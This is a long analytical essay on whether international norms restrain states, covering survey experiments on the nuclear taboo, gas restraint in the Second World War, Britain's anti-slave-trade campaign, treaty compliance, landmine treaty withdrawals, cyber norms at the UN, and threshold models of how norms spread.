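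*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, reports that 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Approval was also 60% when the strike would kill 2 million, or a hundred civilians for each soldier saved. A conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 had 67% support. The small seven-point gap is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" put people off when the death toll was the same. The experiment also found little sign of a separate norm against killing civilians.

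In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000, and one version didn't mention troop deaths. Half of the respondents considered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million.

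| American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 | Preferred a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support rose steadily between these two extremes, as a theory based on costs and benefits would predict. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. No more than half chose one at any level of troop losses, so support looks lower than in 2017, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. People may approve of a strike that would not be their own first choice, and the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers on an online platform, selected to include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

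The respondents were not calculating interests very carefully, either. A strike that cut American losses from 8,000 to nothing attracted more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although each saved 8,000 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues later let everyone choose between a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, one that would kill 2 million, and no strike. Of those who had first chosen to kill 100,000, 11.6% switched to killing 2 million, which would save no more Americans. Support was also almost five times as high among people with many punitive views on domestic issues, such as support for the death penalty, as among those with few or none. Some of these respondents ignored their interests in order to punish, whereas debates about norms and interests tend to assume that people do so in order to behave better.

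In a further experiment in 2025, Sagan and Valentino presented arguments for and against nuclear use side by side. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that most arguments lost their effect once respondents had read the reply. The warning about precedent remained effective, while moral and legal arguments had much less effect. This favours prudence over taboo as an explanation for restraint. But American use would set a precedent that made later use by others more likely only if it weakened an expectation of non-use that states now share, so even the prudent argument depends on a norm.

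### Do the public's views tell us about leaders?

Leaders, rather than voters, order nuclear strikes. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) reasons that if public support for nuclear use is as high and as changeable as surveys suggest, non-use may depend on restraint among elites. Logan attributes the gap between elites and the public partly to most people knowing little about nuclear weapons and seldom thinking about them.

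Public opinion can influence elites, however. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, ran an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that participants were significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons when the public supported it.

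Concern for reputation abroad may restrain governments less than they have assumed. American planners in 1950 expected that a nuclear war would lose them support, particularly in Western Europe. Schwartz (2024) tested this kind of assumption with survey experiments in the United States and India, changing only which country used the weapon. As he reported in Lawfare, people were no more hostile to a nuclear strike by an allied or partner country than to one by their own, and between 37% and 54% supported the strike even when a foreign government was responsible. The result is more useful here because none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation was largely absent.

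All of this evidence comes from survey answers about fictional scenarios, and respondents who choose a strike don't see photographs of the bombed city afterward. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios remove real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an essay on why states have not used the bomb, accepts that the surveys are impressive but calls the literature theoretically problematic.

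Even with these reservations, the surveys weaken one version of the self-interest theory. If presidents had held back because they feared their own voters, we would expect voters to object to nuclear use more than they do. The remaining explanations are that leaders feared the consequences or believed nuclear use is wrong. Accurate, low-yield weapons may eventually help distinguish these explanations. If leaders have mainly worried about escalation and mass death, they should be tempted by a weapon expected to cause less of both, while a true taboo would rule out using it too.

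### Why nobody used gas on Europe's battlefields

Chemical weapons offer a different kind of test, because armies had already used them on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use but not their possession, and the main European powers entered the Second World War with stocks or the means to make them. None used gas on a large scale on European battlefields. Germany was murdering enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps during the same war, so humane feeling can't explain its restraint on the battlefield.

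Nye attributes the restraint to fear of retaliation, and much evidence supports this. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, and the Americans kept stocks near the front to back up the threat. We know about these stocks partly because German bombers sank a ship full of American mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari that December. Two countries did use gas in those years, Italy in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and Japan in China, and both chose victims with little ability to retaliate.

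In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Richard Price (1997) argues that deterrence doesn't explain why gas was treated differently from high explosive and fire, which also kill horribly. He traces the stigma back to the Hague Declaration of 1899, in which states renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gases, before any army had made effective ones. Gas was therefore never a normal weapon, and giving it up became part of what European governments meant by being civilised. That idea offered less protection to peoples whom Europeans did not consider civilised. On this reading, Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia is consistent with the stigma as well as with deterrence.

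Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) improved the test by adding two prohibitions that failed. Between the wars, governments had also tried to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships without warning and to protect civilians from bombing. The submarine rule was quite explicit, and Germany accepted it in 1936. Fear of retaliation should have protected cities at least as well as it protected soldiers from gas, but only the limit on gas held.

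Legro explained restraint by the culture of the armed forces, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy regarded the submarine as a weapon against trade, and the Royal Air Force had built its identity around the strategic bomber. No major army had built its plans around gas, which officers considered an awkward weapon that depended on the wind, slowed an advance and forced their own men into masks.

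| Explanation | Gas on European battlefields | Bombing of cities | Gas in Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fits: both sides could retaliate | Doesn't fit: both sides could retaliate, and both bombed | Fits: Ethiopia could not retaliate |
| Stigma | Fits | Fits if the norm against bombing was weaker | Fits only if the norm excluded Ethiopians |
| Military culture | Fits: no army had planned its war around gas | Fits Britain, whose air force was built to bomb | Needs some further explanation |

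Winston Churchill twice tried to override the stigma against gas. In June 1940 General John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using gas against German troops if they landed on the beaches. Some of Dill's staff objected, but Churchill was in favour. The Germans never landed. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against the attacks because they expected retaliation and no decisive gain.

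The 1944 episode suggests that deterrence was enough by itself at that moment, but it doesn't show that deterrence was enough throughout the war. The chiefs had a low opinion of gas partly because their services had neglected it for twenty years. Legro's explanation fits poorly with a simple theory of self-interest. The chiefs weighed advantages and disadvantages, but what they saw as an advantage depended on the kind of war they had trained for.

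### A moral campaign that cost Britain a fortune

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade comes closer to refuting the theory than any of these weapons cases. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, even though British merchants were among the leading carriers and the trade supplied labour to Britain's own sugar colonies. For the next sixty years Britain also used its navy, diplomacy and money to stop other countries' slave ships.

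Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost British society an average of about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. That is not far below the share of world output spent on armed forces in 2016. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign. The naval patrols were the visible expense, but much of the economic loss came through sugar. Planters in Cuba and Brazil kept buying enslaved Africans while planters in Britain's colonies could not, so British producers lost ground to them and British consumers paid more.

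Such an estimate depends on guessing what Britain would have earned if it had carried on, and there is an old argument that it had little to lose. Eric Williams (1944), in *Capitalism and Slavery*, tied abolition to the economic decline of the West Indian colonies. Seymour Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a profitable business.

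Once Britain had banned its own trade, it had a selfish reason to stop everyone else's, since each Spanish or Portuguese slave ship helped a competitor. That explains well why Britain pressed other governments so hard, but not why it put itself at a disadvantage in the first place, or why it didn't just repeal the ban, which would have been cheaper.

Kaufmann and Pape's explanation is domestic politics. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as a sin that was corrupting their own society. When the main parliamentary factions were closely balanced, governments needed the votes of politicians who cared about abolition and made concessions to get them. The campaigners had no material gain to expect and, because they bought sugar, were likely to lose money.

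The case is also unusual because Britain had the strongest navy in the world and could make large sacrifices without risking its survival. It shows that a rich and secure state will sometimes make such sacrifices for a moral cause, but it does not show that a state that feared for its survival would do the same.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Most agreements require much less sacrifice, and states keep most of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this high rate of compliance may be very weak evidence that rules restrain states. States choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer those that require only small changes from what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call an agreement "deep" when it requires a large departure from that baseline. Deeper agreements give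 states more reason to cheat, so they need more enforcement.

A treaty can appear to restrain its members even when it has no effect, if the countries that join were already less likely to break its rules. Suppose 50 countries have governments that favour open trade and restrict foreign payments in 20% of years, while another 50 have governments that don't favour it and restrict payments in 70% of years. Forty countries from the first group and 10 from the second join a treaty against restrictions, which changes nobody's behaviour. Members will still restrict payments in 30% of years and non-members in 60%, so the treaty will appear to halve restrictions.

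The best-known argument over this problem concerns the International Monetary Fund. Under Article VIII of the Fund's rules, a member promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. A member that isn't ready can keep its existing restrictions under Article XIV, with no fixed deadline for removing them. Governments therefore choose whether and when to accept the stricter duty. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted it were significantly less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for economic conditions. They were also more likely to comply when other countries in their region did, which suggests that they were watching their competitors.

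Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that Simmons had controlled only for measurable conditions. A government privately determined to keep its economy open might both accept Article VIII and avoid restrictions, and no data set records that determination. Von Stein modelled the decisions to join and to comply together, so that unmeasured causes of joining could also affect compliance. In her results, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared, and the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

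Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so evidence of screening isn't evidence against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method rests on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of unobserved causes. When they instead used matching to compare countries that had accepted Article VIII with otherwise similar countries that had not, they still found the effect.

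Matching can't correct for a cause that nobody has measured, and von Stein's model corrects for such causes only if its assumptions about them are true. The dispute leaves open how much Article VIII changed behaviour, but it does show that we can't tell whether a treaty restrained states by counting those that signed and kept it. We learn more when keeping the promise suddenly becomes much more harmful to a state's interests.

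### The landmine treaty on Russia's border

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which campaigners and medium-sized powers negotiated outside the usual UN forum, bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and its heavy use of mines there led its neighbours to reconsider their membership. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too.

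A member must give six months' notice before it can leave the treaty. The three Baltic states gave notice in June 2025 and left in December. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine could not leave this way because a member at war stays bound until the fighting ends. Instead, it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

Self-interest would predict this pattern. Finland stayed out of the treaty until 2012 because of its long border with Russia, joined when the danger seemed low, and left when the danger returned. All five countries that withdrew border Russia or its Kaliningrad territory, while the great majority of members, which face no comparable threat, stayed in. Most of them gave up nothing by staying, so their continued membership is weak evidence that the norm restrains them.

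Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister argued that abandoning the ban would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them again. Norway had hosted the treaty negotiations and made humanitarian disarmament part of its foreign policy, so its decision seems to reflect its idea of what kind of country it is. It may also have had less use for mines, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

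The five left in a way that preserved some of the norm. They gave notice, published their reasons, and promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finnemore and Sikkink would take this as evidence that the norm still existed, as they did with America's explanations for its mines in Korea. But these explanations won't lead any of the five to lay fewer mines if it is invaded.

### When a norm changes the interest itself

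Finnemore and Sikkink think it is a mistake to treat norms and rational calculation as opposites. They distinguish regulative norms, which order and constrain behaviour, from constitutive norms, which create new actors, interests or kinds of action. They also describe "strategic social construction", in which people calculate how to change what others want. Britain's abolitionists, for example, traded their votes in Parliament for laws against the slave trade.

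The prisoner's dilemma helps to show the difference. Suppose a norm leads other states to impose a penalty of 3 points on any state that defects alone. This cuts the payoff from 5 to 2, which is enough to make a selfish state hold back if its rival does. The payoff would also be 2 without any penalty if the government came to regard the weapon as worthless or disgusting, and so saw only 2 points of value in being the sole owner. Both states would behave the same way while the penalties lasted, but if the penalties disappeared, only the first would go back to the weapon, because the second doesn't want it.

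For the five countries that left the landmine treaty, the norm had worked in the first way. They still thought mines were useful, and they wanted them back once the threat from Russia outweighed the drawbacks of leaving. The American public seems to view nuclear weapons similarly, since its objections to using them weaken as the military advantage grows. Officials may have absorbed the taboo more deeply, but no president since 1945 has faced a war in which nuclear weapons offered a large gain at little risk, so their belief has not been seriously tested.

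Gas falls somewhere in between. By 1939 most officers in Europe didn't much want to use it. The stigma had probably helped keep it out of their plans and training, but how much is hard to say because they had also disliked it for practical reasons.

The slave trade is the strongest support for the idea that norms can change a state's interests. The trade remained profitable for decades after 1807, and Britain's navy could have protected British slavers from anyone who objected, yet no British government tried to bring it back. A theory that takes a state's interests as given can explain much of what Britain did to its competitors, but not why Britain stopped wanting the trade for itself.

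## How long have norms for new technologies taken?

If governments have to learn what their interests are before they agree on limits, agreement will be slow. Nye made this argument about nuclear weapons for more than a decade, and he usually put the delay at about twenty years. That is roughly right for the treaties he had in mind. Norms for other technologies have taken anywhere from a few years to almost a century, and the estimate for a single technology can change by decades depending on which dates are used.

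### Nye's two decades

*Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) contains an early version of the estimate. Nye argued that American and Soviet leaders separately reached the same conclusions about the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the danger of accidents and false alarms, the spread of the technology to other countries, and the expense and risk of the arms race. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that he couldn't sleep for several days after he became Soviet leader and learned the facts about nuclear power. It took more than two decades for these beliefs to lead to formal cooperation.

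Nye's later estimates differ slightly. *Why we need global rules to prevent cyber war* (2015) gave "two decades" for nuclear technology. He wrote "about two decades" in 2017 and again in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* (2018). *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, in Foreign Affairs (2022), counted two decades from the bombing of Japan to both the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six months later, his statement for the Council on Foreign Relations gave "two to three decades". He did not explain the change, but the wider range would include the 1972 arms limitation agreement.

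The number depends on which agreement stops the clock.

| Agreement | Year | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency founded | 1957 | 12 |
| Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions there | 1959 | 14 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 |
| First strategic arms limitation agreement (SALT I) | 1972 | 27 |
| Suppliers agree to restrain sensitive exports | 1978 | 33 |
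| Reagan and Gorbachev declare that nuclear war must never be fought | 1985 | 40 |

Nye called the test ban the first formal arms-control agreement, though he also thought it could be seen as mainly an environmental treaty. The Antarctic Treaty was arguably an earlier arms-control agreement, although it covered a continent where no country was planning to fight. The atomic energy agency is a more doubtful case, because its founders wanted to promote nuclear power as well as keep it peaceful.

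Much of the delay came before anyone had proposed the agreements that eventually succeeded. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, nine years before the test ban. Ireland began its United Nations campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The years before 1954 were still useful, because governments were learning about the hydrogen bomb and had seen their first plan for international control fail. The figure of two decades therefore includes both the time spent finding a workable idea and the time spent negotiating it.

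The starting date is also open to question. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so there was no rival nuclear power to agree on mutual limits with. Counting from the first Soviet test, the test ban took 14 years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 19. One study covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the treaty depended on a particular balance of power, which might have taken more or less time to emerge in another rivalry.

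Nye conceded in 2017 that the norm life cycle has no metric for time. His figure of two decades therefore measures the time between two events in one case, not how long a norm spends in any stage.

### Eight technologies compared

More cases can show whether the nuclear record is typical. In the table below, "first proposal" means the first prominent international proposal to limit the technology in any way. The first agreement may be non-binding, and the main treaty is the one with the broadest limits now in force. Several of the dates are debatable.

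| Technology | First use or demonstration | First proposal | First agreement | Main treaty | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, Hiroshima | 1946, international control | 1957, atomic energy agency | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 |
| Chemical weapons | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | 1899, Hague conference | 1899, Hague Declaration | 1993, Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 |
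| Biological weapons | 1915, German agents infect livestock | 1925, Geneva conference | 1925, Geneva Protocol | 1972, Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 |
| Outer space | 1957, Sputnik | 1957, Western disarmament proposals | 1963, UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967, Outer Space Treaty | 1967 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1930, new refrigerant demonstrated | 1981, UN work on a treaty begins | 1985, Vienna Convention | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1989 |
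| Blinding lasers | 1982, British warships carry dazzling lasers | 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raise the issue | 1995, same as main treaty | 1995, protocol on blinding lasers | 1998 |
| Landmines | 1862, American Civil War | 1974, limits on some mines | 1980, limits on use | 1997, Ottawa Convention | 1999 |
| Cyber operations | 2007, attacks on Estonia | 1998, Russia | 2015, eleven voluntary norms | None | None |

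Nye wrote in 2017 that two treaties negotiated in the 1970s had banned the production and stockpiling of chemical and biological weapons. The biological treaty does date from that decade, but states did not sign the chemical one until 1993, so his error makes the chemical weapons ban seem to have taken about twenty years less than it did.

The next table gives formation times in years, with each technology's rank from fastest to slowest in brackets. A plus sign means the norm had still not formed in 2026.

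| Technology | First use to first agreement | First use to entry into force | First proposal to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12 (5th) | 25 (3rd) | 24 (4th) |
| Chemical weapons | −16 (1st) | 82 (6th) | 98 (7th) |
| Biological weapons | 10 (4th) | 60 (5th) | 50 (6th) |
| Outer space | 6 (2nd) | 10 (1st) | 10 (2nd) |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 55 (7th) | 59 (4th) | 8 (1st) |
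| Blinding lasers | 13 (6th) | 16 (2nd) | 12 (3rd) |
| Landmines | 118 (8th) | 137 (7th) | 25 (5th) |
| Cyber operations | 8 (3rd) | 19+ | 28+ |

Chemical weapons are either the fastest case or the slowest, depending on which agreement counts as the norm. Governments renounced gas shells in 1899, sixteen years before the first large gas attack, so the formation time measured from that attack is negative. But they took most of a century to ban the weapons entirely. The first agreement did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War, so it would be odd to say that the norm had formed by 1899.

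Refrigerators and spray cans had used ozone-depleting chemicals for decades before two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Until then, nobody had a reason to propose a limit. Work on a treaty began in 1981, and binding controls came eight years later. Counting the years from first use therefore mostly measures how long people didn't know about the damage.

Landmines show that the date of the first proposal can be as hard to fix as the date of first use. The 1974 proposal was to limit how armies used certain mines, and it led to the 1980 agreement. Campaigners formed an international coalition for a complete ban only in 1992. If we count from then, the Ottawa Convention took seven years to enter into force, which would make it the fastest case in the last column.

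Nuclear weapons stay near the middle whichever definition we use. Among the seven technologies with a treaty in force, the median time from first proposal to entry into force is 24 years, the same as for nuclear weapons. This gives Nye's estimate some support, but the estimate is not much use for prediction, since the seven cases range from 8 to 98 years and the median from first use is 59 years.

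Slow ratification explains little of that spread. The seven main treaties took from less than a year to about four years to enter into force after signature. Most of the difference in time between the Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention arose before signature, so faster ratification alone would not have sped up the slow cases much.

### Slow, then fast: women's suffrage

A single figure also misses changes in how fast a norm spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink say women's suffrage, a norm outside security, took eighty-odd years to emerge, from 1848 to 1930, but only twenty states adopted it in that time. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

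The pace at which states adopted equal voting rights rose from roughly one every four years to more than two a year. At the pace before 1930, the next forty-eight states would have taken almost two centuries. Some of the increase came from newly independent countries, which could write equal voting rights into their first constitutions. That can't explain the whole change, though, because many of the later adopters were old states.

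Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards governments did so even without that pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the earliest adopters. The United States and Britain, home to many of the movement's leaders, followed ten to twenty years later. A norm can therefore seem peculiar to a few small countries for decades and then spread quickly.

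The landmine ban followed the same pattern much faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Adoption of both suffrage and the landmine ban sped up after about a third of states had joined, but suffrage took over eighty years to reach that point and the landmine ban took about five, counting from the 1992 campaign. Both norms spread in the way the life cycle describes, but it explains very little about how long each one took.

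### The cyber case

Nye applied his estimate most often to cyber operations, a case that is still unfinished. Russia raised the subject at the United Nations in 1998, seeking a treaty against electronic and information weapons, including propaganda. (Nye gives the year as 1999 in his 2017 paper and as 1998 in his 2018 article.) China and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mainly Asian states, later supported the idea.

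The United States saw the proposal as an attempt to limit American capabilities and argued that nobody could verify such a treaty. *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach* (Nye, 2021) explains that often the only difference between a cyber weapon and a harmless program is the user's intent, which inspectors can't check the way they can count missiles.

Governments agreed to a study instead of negotiating a treaty. A Group of Governmental Experts, with members from fifteen states, first met in 2004. The experts could not commit their governments, although they generally reflected their governments' positions. Early work produced little, but later groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Membership rose to twenty and then twenty-five. About seventy countries wanted to take part, but each additional member made agreement harder.

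The 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms. The experts avoided having to define a weapon by concentrating on targets. Under the norms, states should not attack critical infrastructure that the public depends on, or the emergency teams that respond to computer attacks. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks, and they should help when another state asks. They should also report software vulnerabilities responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December.

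In the same month, the attack on Ukraine's power grid left roughly 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. In Foreign Affairs, Nye attributed the attack to Russia but argued that the norms still had value, since other states could use them to justify a response and recruit allies. He wrote that cyber norms were developing "slowly but steadily", as norms for other technologies had.

The expert group of 2016 and 2017, however, failed to agree on a report. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, the group deadlocked over self-defence and international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war. A right to use force in self-defence against a computer attack could give a stronger state an excuse for war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies to continue the work: a Russian-sponsored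 working group open to every member state and another expert group backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021.

A second open working group then met for four years under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. On 11 July 2025 it agreed by consensus to create a permanent UN forum, now called the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers this a real achievement after a quarter-century of temporary bodies. The group had also set up a directory of diplomats and technical experts whom governments can contact during an incident. But its final report added no new norms and left open how international law applies to particular cyber operations.

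Old disputes resurfaced as soon as the new forum met. At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia challenged how the UN secretariat had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The first full session took place from 20 to 24 July, after the working group's June deadline. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements there, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from NAMIB, a Russian information-security association.

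Every state has a veto, because the forum decides by consensus. Companies and research groups can apply to attend, but a single government can block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. The delegates did agree on agendas for 2026 and 2027, and they scheduled the first meetings of two specialist groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. One group will work on security threats and the other on helping poorer countries build expertise. A conference in the fifth year of the cycle, provisionally 2031, will review how the forum works.

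Cyber norms took 17 years to get from Russia's proposal to a first substantial agreed text. After 28 years, there is still no binding treaty. Changed behaviour is the hardest standard to meet, and Meyer thinks states have frequently broken the norms. He cites the apparently widespread practice of planting malicious software in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems.

The history after 2015 fits poorly with Nye's description of slow but steady progress. Governments have since built better institutions around the eleven norms and reaffirmed them several times, but the list has not changed in eleven years. This doesn't prove failure, since a twelfth norm might not be worth much if states ignore the first eleven. But there is no sign that passing the twenty-year mark brought states closer to a treaty.

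### Which cases get counted

An average formation time for successful norms leaves out the proposals that failed. Most lists of norms omit temperance, for example, because it never became one. Similarly, a commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1922 and 1923, but governments never adopted them as a treaty. If half of all proposals succeed after an average of twenty years and the other half never succeed, the twenty-year average would badly mislead anyone judging a new proposal, because it leaves out the even chance that the proposal will fail.

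Some norms form quickly and then disappear, so formation times alone can make a short-lived norm look like a success. The 1899 Hague conference that renounced gas shells also banned dropping explosives from balloons. The ban took effect in 1900 and expired after five years. States tried to renew it in 1907, but several major powers did not join, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War.

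Leaving out unfinished cases causes a different error. A study of only completed treaties will tend to include the fast ones, because the slow ones are still under negotiation. Studies of norms for recent technologies are especially prone to this error. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists cyber and information warfare, data privacy, artificial intelligence and biotechnology as "nascent" in a chart of international norms, and notes that many technology norms are still in initial negotiations.

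A rough calculation shows how much leaving out cases without a treaty in force can matter. Of the seven technologies in the table with a treaty in force, five got there within 25 years of the first proposal. Adding cyber operations and two unfinished nuclear limits lowers that rate to five in ten. Nehru proposed the first of these limits, a halt to nuclear tests, in 1954. A treaty to ban all tests has been open for signature since 1996, but too few of the required states have ratified it. The General Assembly called for the second, a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, in 1993, and negotiators have yet to produce a treaty.

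Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, don't belong in that calculation yet because the proposal to ban them is less than 25 years old. Nye noted in his Oman Observer column that more than a decade of UN diplomacy had failed to produce a ban, but counting the proposal as a failure would be as wrong as leaving it out of every calculation. Statisticians include such cases by using the fact that the process has lasted at least this long.

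Another risk is choosing the starting date after seeing the result. By Nye's dates for computer networking, the eleven norms of 2015 came 46 years after the first network (1969), 32 years after the domain name system and the first viruses (1983), 26 years after the World Wide Web (1989), and about 20 years after browsers became widely available (mid-1990s). In 2015 Nye wrote that serious cyber vulnerability was nearly two decades old, which puts its start in the mid-1990s. By 2017 he had moved the start to the late 1990s, which kept cyber cooperation at about two decades.

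That shift is only a few years, but economies came to depend on the internet gradually, so almost any year in the 1990s could be chosen as the starting point. The first formal proposal is a better starting point because its date is recorded. But it also introduces a bias, because governments that are slow to notice a danger will also be slow to propose anything, and the figures will leave out that delay.

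### How far the nuclear case can be stretched

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for artificial intelligence from nuclear history, and several include warnings about the method. Toby Ord points out that history provides no counterfactual, so nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hydrogen bomb to see whether a test ban would have come sooner. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that nuclear weapons are a single case and that the record may be biased. Studying more nuclear treaties doesn't solve the single-case problem, because the same two superpowers negotiated most of them during the same rivalry.

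Hatz still defends the comparison. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, examples of what not to do, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. The two technologies don't have to be closely alike for these uses, but they do for estimating how long a new norm will take, because the estimate assumes that whatever slowed the nuclear powers will slow other governments by a similar amount.

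In 2011, Nye noted several differences between nuclear and computer attacks. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while an intrusion into a computer network can go unnoticed for long periods. A computer attacker can also do a little damage at a time, whereas even the smallest nuclear attack crosses a major threshold. But frequent computer attacks give governments more experience to learn from than nuclear strategists had, and bodies that set technical rules for the internet already existed.

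Nye suggested that chemical and biological weapons might be a better comparison for cyber operations because of the differences in destructive power. He did not use that comparison to estimate how long cyber norms would take. The biological weapons treaty entered into force 60 years after the weapons were first used, and the chemical weapons treaty 82 years after. A forecaster who used that comparison would have expected cyber norms to take much longer than two decades.

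## Why do some norms form in months and others in decades?

A norm forms quickly when few governments are waiting for others to move first and the key governments have little to give up. Sociologists have studied the first condition with models and experiments. Past negotiations are better evidence about the second, including those for four treaties whose final talks each took less than a year.

### How one missing state can stop a cascade

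Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked why one crowd riots while an almost identical crowd does not. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The same reasoning applies to a government that doesn't want to be the only one giving up a weapon.

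Suppose 100 states are considering a treaty, and each will join once the number of members reaches its threshold. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one state at each. The state with threshold 0 joins first, which brings in the state with threshold 1. Those two bring in the state with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the state with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first state would still join, but no other state would join a treaty with only one member, so membership would stay at one.

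Thresholds also determine how long a cascade takes. The table assumes that governments reconsider once a year.

| Thresholds among 100 states | Final membership | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| One state at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but the state at 1 moves to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 states at 0, 20 at 10, 30 at 30 and 40 at 60 | 100 | 4 |
| The same, but one state at 0 moves to 10 | 9 | 1 |

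The four-year cascade is as fragile as the hundred-year one. In the last row, 91 states stay outside the treaty, although 21 of them would join if it had one more member.

If *r*(*t*) is the share of states that have joined by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold for joining is at or below *x*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops when *r*(*t* + 1) = *r*(*t*), meaning that no more states join. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. A treaty with nine members may have failed because no state was willing to join tenth, even if many would have joined after that.

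*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) questions the assumption that everyone follows a threshold exactly. In the model, people sometimes join too early, wait too long or drop out. At the lower of the two main noise levels, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one participant has about a 45% chance of joining in that round. This was enough to bridge most small gaps in the thresholds, and it made the outcomes much more predictable. Governments also join treaties for accidental reasons, such as a change of foreign minister, so a real cascade is probably sturdier than the table suggests.

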